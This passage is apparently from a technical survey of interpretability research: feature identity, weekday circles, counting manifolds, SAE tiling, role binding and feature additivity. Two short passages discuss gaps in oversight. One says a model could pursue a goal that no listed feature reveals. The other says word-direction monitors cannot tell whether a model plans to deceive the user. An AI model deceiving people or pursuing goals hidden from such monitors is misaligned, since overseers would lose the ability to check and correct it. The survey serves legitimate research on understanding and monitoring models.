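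Another commenter asked what would happen if fine-tuning (further training on new data) taught the model which animals score highly in Scrabble. This could add a 51st attribute. New circuits would read an "elephant" direction that included it, while old circuits would still read the original direction, so "elephant" would no longer refer to one thing. Bushnaq answered that a good interpretability tool should report two related features, and that the same could happen in an ordinary model if fine-tuning shifted the elephant direction slightly to reduce interference. But the two directions would be hard to tell apart, because if the new attribute had a typical weight, their cosine would be about 0.99, far above the 0.7 threshold that researchers often use to match latents.

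### Identifying features by their readers

Bushnaq's answers rely on the criterion that a feature is whatever some circuit reads. By this criterion, all 1,050 directions in his example are features, even though they don't form a dictionary for the activations. The criterion also distinguishes the two networks with identical vectors for blue eggs and red cubes.

The criterion can also rule features out. For example, a network that draws animals might use its early layers to turn a request into fifty numbers, for furriness, tail length and so on, and its later layers to draw a picture from those numbers. An SAE trained on the later layers might find latents for "giraffe" and, if it were larger, "fat giraffe". But no later circuit reads "giraffe", so only the fifty numbers are features here. Someone could set them by hand and get a picture of a unicorn, even if the network had no unicorns in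 its training data.

This problem may be less severe in language models, because they do many unrelated tasks and an SAE has to divide its dictionary among them. The SAE might then learn fifty latents for animals rather than a thousand.

The criterion requires a definition of a circuit. Every neuron in an MLP reads the direction given by its input weights, so if the criterion is taken literally, an MLP layer could have as many features as neurons, and most of them would be no easier to understand. Bushnaq would instead first break the network's weights into simple circuits, then look at which directions those circuits read and write.

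His example is also hypothetical. He suspects that such cases are common, because a language model contains many circuits and there is little reason for them to share one list of features, but he calls this a guess. If he is right, the component account can still include a list of features, but that list isn't a decomposition of the activations. The account would also have to include how the features are related, since changing "size" changes what the elephant circuits read.

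### The circle of weekdays

Each of Bushnaq's features is a single number. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, look for features that need several numbers. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler features that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, such as different breeds of dog.

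A point on a circle is a good candidate. Its coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) aren't independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possibilities for the other. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. One rotation can therefore replace seven separate rules, but only if the model uses the two coordinates together.

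Engels and colleagues found circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years formed circles in calendar order. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on an irreducibility score. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable features of this kind.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 correctly, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

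For Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of that token's activation vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. The plane of the circle therefore contains nearly all the information these models use about which day the prompt names. When the researchers tried other positions in the plane, inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle.

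This test can't show whether the positions between two days mean anything, because every answer had to be one of the seven days. Engels and colleagues looked at this separately by comparing phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral, "very early" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously.

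### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that it does. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and tested the parts of the ring between those averages, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

Moving an activation around the ring at a steady speed in layer 2 changed the model's behaviour in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28 least at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards like spokes. Earlier research had found that models are less sensitive to such changes around activations that real inputs produce.

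If the ring represented time of day, moving along it should change the hour that the model predicts after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring, computed from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The shifts that Engels and colleagues saw do occur, but clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

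The stretches between days don't seem to represent uncertainty either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near one day's spoke rather than falling between the two, and moved towards the centre as the day became less certain. When both days were equally likely, activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

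In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were so widely scattered that they at first seemed to fill the gaps between days. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven separate clusters. So context mostly shifts all seven days together rather than moving one day toward another.

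Other researchers had reported smooth changes in behaviour when they moved activations along the ring. Gupta and colleagues found the same when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the differences between days. An intervention at layer 2 is a better test of how the model uses the ring.

The sensitivity results are less conclusive than the others. Much of the effect came from the model's scores for the names of the days, although a weaker pattern remained without them. Low sensitivity also may not always mark activations that real inputs produce. Days are discrete, so the results may not carry over to a continuous property like colour, which the researchers did not test.

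A spoke is a direction with a strength, here roughly the model's confidence in that day. The component account could therefore describe the circle as seven ordinary features packed into a plane, like the five directions in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. If the circular feature takes only seven exact positions, it is also reducible under the strict definition. It counts as a mixture because two-sevenths of the inputs lie on a line through two of the positions and so share the same value of one coordinate.

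But the order of the days is still part of the representation. With even spacing, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. A circuit that rotates the plane would use this arrangement, while one that only checks for Tuesday would not. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that a model can arrange a repeating concept in a circle without using the circle for its arithmetic, so we can't tell from the geometry alone which kind of circuit is present.

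### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for a circuit that uses a whole curve. It covers how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

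Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. A weighted sum of activations also predicted the count well, which alone could have suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line. They explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, but a single line would make nearby counts too hard to distinguish. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts similar and separates distant ones.

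Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million also describe the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents are active, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Each latent contributes to many different counts, so this is a clear case of features identified by how shared parts combine.

Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the six-dimensional space greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break but had little effect on other tokens. They also took a line of 42 characters and replaced its position in the space with the average position for a different character count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

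The best reason to treat the curve as a unit is how the next step of the computation uses it. The line width has its own curve, and some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at an offset, so that the match is strongest when a certain number of characters remain on the line. Together, several heads with different offsets give a good estimate of the remaining space. One rotation works for the whole range of counts, whereas a description in terms of latents needs many separate connections between count latents and width latents.

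Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax" on descriptions made of separate latents. But they needed the latents to find the curve. They first tried without them and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. Describing the curve also requires knowing which variable it represents, which is easy for a character count and much harder for most concepts.

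### What an SAE does to a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose a more general model. Instead of a sum of scaled directions, an activation vector is a sum of points, each on its own curve or surface:

*x* = (point on manifold 1) + (point on manifold 2) + …

A manifold is a smooth shape such as a line, a circle or the surface of a sphere. Only a few manifolds contribute to the activations for any one input. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this description reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

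An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of latents that are active everywhere on it and whose directions span the space it lies in. It can also tile the manifold, with each latent covering one region. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and mostly found a messy mixture of the two. Rebuilding a manifold took many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, and the latents overlapped. For calendar years, many SAEs had latents for the last digit, each active for every tenth year, along with latents for the decade.

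This could explain part of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, since latents can tile the same curve in many ways. It could also explain why amplifying a single latent often works poorly, because a latent that covers one patch of a curve may push the activation off the curve. Descriptions of individual latents can also be inadequate. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the line-break analysis on open models and found that automatic labels often missed the latents' role in counting.

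To recover the manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 when latent *i* is active and −1 when it isn't. They model the probability of a pattern of active latents as proportional to

exp(sum of *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ over all pairs + sum of *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

where *h*ᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active overall, and *J*ᵢⱼ for how its activity depends directly on that of latent *j*. Latents that span a manifold together have positive values of *J*. Latents that cover separate regions have strongly negative ones, because the activation can only be in one region at a time. Both are signs that two latents belong together.

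In a test on nine latents for colours, days and temperature, these values separated the three groups well, but the similarity of the latents' directions did not. This casts some doubt on the grouping method that Engels and colleagues used, although nine latents is a small test. On a full SAE, the new method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one for uncertainty about scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing.

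They conclude that interpretability should treat geometric objects as its basic units. The counting results support this for counts, where attention heads rotate a whole curve, but the weekday results are a reason not to assume it elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues also report smooth changes when they steer between days, but this doesn't show that a model uses the positions in between. If the right unit depends on what a circuit reads, there may be no general answer. One model could contain both a circuit that only checks for Tuesday, which uses a direction, and a circuit that rotates the plane, which uses the whole plane.

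### Knowledge that no feature represents

The criterion also allows for knowledge that no circuit reads. Lewis Smith argues in his essay on the strong feature hypothesis that a network can know something tacitly, meaning that its behaviour reflects knowledge that no part of it explicitly represents. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who criticised the assumption that there is "no computation without representation".

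One argument for it is that explicit representation has to stop somewhere. A chess program might contain a representation of the board, but it still has to choose a move on that internal board, which is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If it looked up an explicit rule, it would still need some way to apply the rule. Eventually, some part of the program must act correctly without looking up a rule. For example, a program could move knights correctly using many small circuits, without any feature for "knights move like this".

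Smith's clearest example is the chess program AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because the positions that follow A turned out better across a long search. Something must record the choice of A, but the reason for it may be contained only in the search as a whole, with no single place in the program that represents it.

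The line-break circuit is a simpler case. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for the current count, the line width, the characters remaining and the next word. The connections between these features encode the rule that a line should end when the next word won't fit, and the model doesn't need a further feature for it. A list of features omits this kind of knowledge, but the structural account can describe it as wiring.

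No one knows whether tacit knowledge is common in language models, and some of the disagreement is about what to call a representation. Smith is mainly concerned with plans to make models safe by listing all their features and checking for dangerous ones. Bacteria act as if they were trying to maximise their reproduction, but nothing in a bacterium represents that goal. If a model could pursue a goal in the same way, a complete list of its features might contain no sign of the goal.

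## Telling apart the same parts in different roles

A list of features can leave out how those features are related, even when the network represents each one explicitly. "The dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" involve the same dog, man and act. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one direction for each word, the two sentences would have identical activation vectors, and no later layer could recover who bit whom. To distinguish the sentences, the network needs binding, a record of which item fills which role.

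### What a constituent has to do

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in how well they can express directed relations like this one. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys mechanisms that might overcome this limit.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared networks with symbolic systems, in which complex symbols have simpler ones as constituents. One of their examples is the inference from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" to "turtles are slower than Ferraris". It works only if "rabbits" is the same constituent in both premises, even though rabbits are the faster party in the first and the slower party in the second. So binding has to distinguish an item's roles while still representing it as the same item in each. A network with unrelated codes for rabbits as the faster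 party and rabbits as the slower party would distinguish the roles but would not represent that the same item fills both.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, but they gave no way to tell whether one had, as Lovering and Pavlick (2022) point out in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. Lovering and Pavlick proposed tests and ran them on image models. Each picture combined a layout, a shape and a type of outline, and one test checked whether removing one of these from the model's representation left the others intact. The models passed that test but failed the tests of whether the parts caused their answers. These concepts are also plain conjunctions, in which order doesn't matter, so the tests don't cover cases like the dog and the man.

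It is also unclear what a network's constituents are. In a sentence they are words and phrases, but in a network they could be neurons, directions or whole activation vectors. In 2020, the philosopher Ryan Nefdt raised the puzzle of which of these count as meaningful parts.

### Multiplying items by roles

Paul Smolensky replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn with the tensor product representation, which he published in 1990. Each item and each role has a vector. The network binds an item to a role by multiplying every number in the item's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a matrix with a row for each item coordinate and a column for each role coordinate. It then adds up the matrices for all the item-role pairs.

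Let dog be (1, 0) and man (0, 1), and let agent, the one who bites, be (1, 0) and patient, the one bitten, (0, 1). Writing ⊗ for the multiplication and leaving out the verb, we get:

| Sentence | Pairs | Matrix | Plain sum of dog and man |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bites the man | dog ⊗ agent + man ⊗ patient | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | (1, 1) |
| The man bites the dog | man ⊗ agent + dog ⊗ patient | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | (1, 1) |

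A later layer recovers the biter by multiplying the matrix by the agent vector, which gives 1 times the first column plus 0 times the second. The result is (1, 0), the dog, for the first sentence and (0, 1), the man, for the second. Multiplying by the patient vector instead recovers the one who was bitten.

This works because the two role vectors are perpendicular. If patient were (0.6, 0.8) instead, multiplying the first sentence's matrix by agent would give dog + 0.6 × man. The later layer could still recover dog alone by multiplying by (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with agent and 0 with patient. Zhang and McCoy (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that such unbinding vectors always exist if no role vector is a combination of the others.

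Tensor products keep the dog's vector the same in both sentences, as the rabbit example requires. A network that has learned the agent role can also apply it to a cat after learning only a vector for "cat". Roles needn't be grammatical. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the numerator of a fraction as an example.

The drawback is that two vectors of 1,000 numbers produce a matrix of a million. Vector-symbolic architectures, a family of methods that build on Smolensky's, mostly compress the matrix to the length of the original vectors, which makes recovery approximate. Circular convolution, for example, adds up the entries along diagonals that wrap round the edges of the matrix. This turns the two matrices above into (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are still different.

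Another method in this family uses vectors of zeros and ones. It shuffles the second vector in a fixed way and compares it with the first, writing 1 wherever the two differ. Without the shuffle, "dog, man" and "man, dog" would have the same code. Anyone who has the code and one of the original vectors can recover the other. The vectors must be extremely long. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence on whether trained networks use vector-symbolic methods.

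### Slots, pointers and tags

A network can also bind without multiplying vectors together. In additive matrix binding, each role has a fixed matrix that moves its item to a different part of activation space:

*r* = *Ax* + *By*

Here *x* is the agent and *y* is the patient. Swapping them changes *r*, because *A* and *B* transform the same vector differently. If both matrices are random rotations, the directions for items as agents will be nearly perpendicular to those for items as patients, so a later layer can read either set by projection. However, this puts twice as many directions in the same space, which increases interference.

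Giving each role its own matrix is closer to using tensor products than it looks. Zhang and McCoy assume that the network applies a linear map to the tensor product to fit it into an activation vector. For any one role, taking the item's tensor product with the role vector and then applying that map is a linear function of the item, so each role has its own matrix.

Matrix binding also resembles attention in transformers. An attention head applies a matrix to information from another token and adds the result to the residual stream, as if writing to a slot. The match is imperfect because each head's matrix has low rank, and different heads may not write to separate places. *Attention as Binding* (2025) suggests comparing a head's keys, the vectors it searches, to roles and its values, the vectors it copies, to items.

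A transformer has a separate vector for every token, so it doesn't need to put a whole relation into one vector. Wattenberg and Viégas describe two alternatives. One token can hold a pointer, which records the position of another token, or the two tokens can hold matching tags, like database records that share an ID.

### Echo features and missed relations

If networks do bind in these ways, a dictionary learned from their activations could mislead researchers. Suppose a layer stores *x* + *Ay*, where *x* and *y* are each built from the same *m* concepts. An SAE would probably find 2*m* directions, one for each concept as part of *x* and another for the same concept as part of *y*. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. The dictionary would list "dog" twice as unrelated entries, even though the same matrix *A* maps every *x* feature to its echo. Finding one linear map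 that pairs many latents in a real dictionary would be strong evidence of echo features and would help to organise the dictionary.

Echo features could also explain why the direction that best predicts a behaviour sometimes controls it poorly. If a layer adds *A* times the previous token's vector to the current one, a model's direction for toxic content, *v*, has an echo, *Av*, which indicates that the previous token was toxic. A toxicity probe trained only on the harmless last tokens of prompts would find *Av*. But if the next token depends mostly on *v*, subtracting *Av* would do little to reduce toxicity. Effective steering might require subtracting different amounts of *v* and *Av*.

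A dictionary could also miss relations altogether. If a network multiplies two concept vectors, *m* concepts can produce *m*² combinations, and most will be rare. An SAE might have latents for "inspiring" and "architecture", but its training data might contain too few examples of inspiring architecture for it to learn the combination. Tags could be even harder to find, because they only need to differ from one another within a text. The network could in principle use different ones each time, in which case no direction would recur often enough for an SAE to learn it. Wattenberg and Viégas describe all these arguments as conjectural.

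*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one kind of dictionary fails to distinguish roles. The dictionary has one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary, chosen because increasing it raises that word's score on average. Researchers have proposed using such a dictionary to monitor a model's thinking before it answers. But a list of active words would look the same whether the model planned to deceive the user or the user planned to deceive the model.

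The test used 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger, with either person as the agent. Dawlah and colleagues varied the grammar and word order so that neither gave away the roles. They then trained linear probes to tell which role a person had, using the activation at the end of the sentence:

| What the probe could read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
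|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| What remains without the active word directions | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| A random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Up to 16 active word directions | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. The models clearly record who did what, but almost none of that information is in the word directions.

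This is a case of missed relations, but the dictionary was built around single words. An SAE trained on the same activations might have found latents for "doctor as agent". The word directions do matter for binding in one of the three models. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active ones at the person's own token, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%, and removing random directions did much less harm. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding.

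### Tags in language models

The first detailed evidence for tags came from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They gave LLaMA 30B short texts, for example one that placed Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's without naming either city, and asked which city one of the people lived in. Their hypothesis was that the model adds a binding ID to each token's vector:

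vector at "Alice" = Alice + ID for the first pair

vector at "France" = France + ID for the first pair

Bob and Thailand get the ID for the second pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches his. A person and the paired country can have different ID vectors, as long as the model matches them.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over many texts. They then added it to one token and subtracted it from the other, which should swap the IDs without changing the names or countries. They measured accuracy against the original text:

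| IDs swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either set of IDs alone made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, while swapping both sets restored the original matches. Vectors of the same length in random directions did not have this effect.

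The scheme uses only addition, but it can still represent which country belongs to Alice because the tokens have separate vectors. If the model added all four vectors together, the total would contain both people, both countries and both sets of IDs, and would be the same whichever country was hers.

The results also make tags look easier to find than Wattenberg and Viégas feared. Swapping IDs using an average over many texts wouldn't work if the model chose new IDs for each text, so the ID for a second pair must be fairly consistent across texts. An SAE could therefore have a latent for it. Someone reading the latent's description would learn only that a token belonged to the second pair, and would have to compare tokens to find out which ones belonged together.

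IDs also transferred between tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the IDs and replaced them with IDs estimated from the same task or a different one. Accuracy was 88% with IDs from the same task, 71% with IDs from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with IDs from biographies, compared with about 30% when they added nothing back. The mechanism became more reliable in larger models, but they found one question-answering task in which the model bound items directly instead of using IDs.

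### Looking up an answer in a long list

Two or three pairs are easy to keep apart by their order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They compared three ways in which a model could retrieve an answer, using pairs of prompts like these:

- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
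- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They ran the model on the second prompt and copied the activation vector at its last token into the run on the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer shows what the copied vector contained:

| What the vector contained | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| A position: the second group | Jam |
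| A word: the group with Ann | Ale |
| A pointer: the token "pie" | Pie |

With 20 groups, position determined the answer almost by itself near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and many of the others came from groups near the right position. The word and the pointer compensated where position was imprecise. Which of the two mattered more depended on the order within the group. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, so the model can search for Tim and find tea. But a token can't receive information from later tokens, so the vector at "Tim" can't include tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to set up a pointer to "Tim" earlier.

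Copying a pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from copying the answer "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which the first prompt never mentions. When they copied the vector into the first prompt at the same layer as before, the model did not answer "cod". It did answer "cod" when they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval. So the earlier vector held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt.

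They then predicted the model's choice with a formula. Each group *i* gets the score

(bell curve centred on the position) + (bonus if *i* contains the word) + (bonus if the pointer leads to *i*)

and the bell curve is wider for positions in the middle of the list. On one task with Gemma-2-2B, the predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Assuming that the model always picks the group at the exact position gave 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. Leaving out the position gave 0.67.

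So these models have no single tag for the fact that Tim loves tea. An intervention on the order of the groups could change the answer at the start of a list but have little effect in the middle. As filler sentences between groups lengthened the text, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the models relied less on the word, and positions in the first half of the list, except the very first, became nearly useless.

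*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looked for these signals in the vectors that attention heads compare. Using 3,000 prompts with nine pairs each, it recovered one subspace for order and a larger one for the words themselves.

### A grid of people and relations

People in real texts have more than one attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used longer texts in which each entity has several, for instance where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now:

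| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

In layer 15 of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions in a city's activation vector were enough to read off both of the city's numbers (2 and 2 for Berlin). Plotting the cities along the two main directions gave a rough grid, with entities in order along one direction and relations in order along the other.

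To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?". The model has to infer the relation from Perm and combine it with Jose. They moved the activation for a city to different points on the grid and measured the city's score as an answer. The score was highest when the city was in its own cell and fell smoothly as it moved away. Disturbing the activations within the grid's plane made the models much less accurate, while doing so in a random plane had little or no effect. When they moved the example city to the next relation, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the city in the next column rose.

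This is good evidence for identifying a binding by how shared parts combine. Ten entities with five relations would make fifty cells, but the model needs only two directions to locate any of them. A pair of strengths identifies each cell, and cells in the same row or column share one of the two. However, the texts were artificial, and both strengths depend on the order in which things appear. Given the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the grid may well blur in a long text.

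### One latent for every item in every role

A defender of the component account can reply that a list of components could still be enough. The matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] can be written as the vector (1, 0, 0, 1), which is the sum of a direction for "dog as agent" and one for "man as patient". A dictionary with one latent for every item in every role could therefore represent both sentences correctly.

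Zhang and McCoy built such dictionaries for three language models and three embedding models. Their sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", with five verbs and 77 occupations that could each be subject or object. Each dictionary needs 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 latents to describe all 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences. They calculated the latents from a fitted tensor product representation instead of training an SAE. The latents reconstructed between 92% and 99% of the variation in the activations. On average, at least 95% of the time, a latent was more active on a sentence that had its item in its role than on one that didn't. For ordinary TopK SAEs, which had no labels to learn from, the figure was between 73% and 98%.

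In simple sentences, 10,000 nouns in two roles need only 20,000 latents, so Zhang and McCoy seem too pessimistic in thinking that the number of combinations would be hopelessly large for ordinary language. Two roles are not enough for "the dog bit the man and the cat bit the mouse", because the active latents would show two agents and two patients but not who bit whom. Giving each of 20 clauses its own two roles would raise the total to 400,000, still far below the 10 million latents that Gurnee and colleagues used to study line breaks. The number becomes unmanageable when items bind to other items, as adjectives do to nouns, because 10,000 concepts form 100 million ordered pairs.

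The lack of any connection between the entries is therefore a stronger objection than the size of the list. A plain list doesn't record that "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" involve the same dog, and the inference about turtles and Ferraris depends on that kind of connection. It also gives no prediction for a pair that has never occurred. If the training data never included a linguist as an object, nothing in training would lead an SAE to learn a latent for that pair, whereas a tensor product representation could construct it from "linguist" and "object".

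Unseen pairs of word and role are also a better test than familiar ones. For most of the models, Zhang and McCoy's tensor product encoder had 128 or 256 numbers for each of 82 words and four for each of three roles. That is enough to give every word in every role an unrelated vector, so a good fit on familiar pairs shows only that the vectors for the pairs add up to the activation. Their interventions have the same limitation. In the three language models, replacing "actor as subject" with "linguist as subject" had almost exactly the same effect as copying the activation from a sentence about a linguist, but unrelated vectors would allow the same replacement.

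In the harder test, the encoder's training data never included seven of the occupations as subjects or seven others as objects. The encoder then explained 95.1% of the variation in embeddings of sentences with unseen pairings of occupation and role, compared with 97.3% for sentences with familiar pairings. Part of this success might not involve roles, because an embedding could include a component that indicates only that the text mentions, for example, a linguist.

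A test on small recurrent networks avoids this problem. These networks read six numbers and either copied or reversed them, so order mattered. For each position, the researchers left out one number when training the encoder. They then tested the networks on sequences containing these missing pairs of number and position, replacing each network's own representation with the encoder's approximation. Accuracy averaged 94% across six networks and ranged from 82% to 100%. This is hard to explain unless the networks represent a number in similar ways in different positions.

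The evidence on unseen pairs is more limited for the internal activations of language models. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs of people and tested them on the third, accuracy at the person's own token was only 59% to 64%. Accuracy was below chance at the end of the sentence, but the test makes little sense there because every sentence has both an agent and a patient, and nothing marks which person the probe should classify. The binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt transferred between tasks are more encouraging. A tag estimated from coloured shapes still worked fairly well on people and countries, so it can't depend much on the items it usually accompanies. A dictionary could list that tag as a latent, but it would still need a rule for how tags combine with items and how the model matches them.

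## Whether the effects of features add up

If the effects of features added up, someone could measure each feature's effect on a model's output separately and predict the effect of any group by summing. A list of features would then need no other rule for combining them. When that prediction fails, the features interact, and interaction is one of the four kinds of arrangement in the structural account.

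### Measuring an interaction

Suppose that adding feature A to a model's activations raises the logit of some word by 2, and adding feature B raises it by 3. If the effects add up, adding both raises it by 5. If adding both raises it by 8 instead, the interaction is the difference:

interaction = (effect of both) − (effect of A) − (effect of B) = 8 − 2 − 3 = 3

A negative interaction means that the features weaken or duplicate each other.

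This test distinguishes the two egg and cube networks, which had identical activation vectors. One network scores a blue egg by adding colour and shape. Starting from the vector (0, 0), colour and shape each raise the score by 1 and together raise it by 2, so the interaction is 0. The other network has the detector ReLU(colour + shape − 1). From the same starting vector, neither has any effect alone, but together they raise the output to 1, so the interaction is 1.

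Whether the effects of two features add up depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose feature A doubles the odds of a word, feature B triples them, and both together multiply them by six. Starting from odds of 1, A adds 1, B adds 2, and both together add 5. The interaction is 2, the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. In logits, which are logarithms of odds, the effects are 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79, so the interaction is zero.

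An interaction also doesn't refute the linear representation hypothesis. Even when the activation vector is an exact sum of feature directions, later layers can respond to particular combinations of features, as the blue-egg detector does.

### Keeping and removing latents

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, ran this kind of test on SAE latents. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one position in one layer. They subtracted the contributions of a random subset of these latents from the activation vector and left the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part the SAE had not reconstructed. They then ran the rest of the model and recorded a logit or a difference between logits, such as the logit for the correct form of a verb minus the logit for an incorrect form.

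They did this for 384 subsets per prompt. Using 256 of them, they fitted an additive model, which has a constant and one fixed effect for each latent, and then predicted the other 128. Their score is the share of the variation in the output that the additive model misses. A calculation with two features, each present in half of the subsets, gives a sense of the scale:

| Output with neither, A, B and both | Interaction | Variation that the best additive model misses |
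|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0, 2, 3, 8 | 3 | 6% |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 100% |

The additive model misses only 6% of the variation in the second row, even though the interaction accounts for 3 of the 8. In the third row, which is a pure AND, it still captures two-thirds. Interactions can therefore be sizeable even when the score is low.

The fitted model also predicts the combined effect better than adding up effects measured one feature at a time. In the second row, it estimates an effect of 3.5 for A and 4.5 for B, because it averages over subsets with and without the other feature. It predicts 7.25 for both together, while the separately measured effects sum to 5.

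Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. At one layer in the second half of each model, the additive model typically left 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation unexplained. It also ranked the subsets by effect almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents raised the correlation to 0.996. But in 5% to 13% of cases, depending on the behaviour, the additive model wrongly predicted whether removing a subset would raise or lower the output.

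Effects were less additive in early layers. The table gives the variation missed at an early and a late layer for three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 11% → 1% | 18% → 2% | 20% → 26% |
| Recalling a fact | 17% → 8% | 27% → 6% | 28% → 9% |
| Finding the indirect object | 23% → 7% | 13% → 2% | 22% → 18% |

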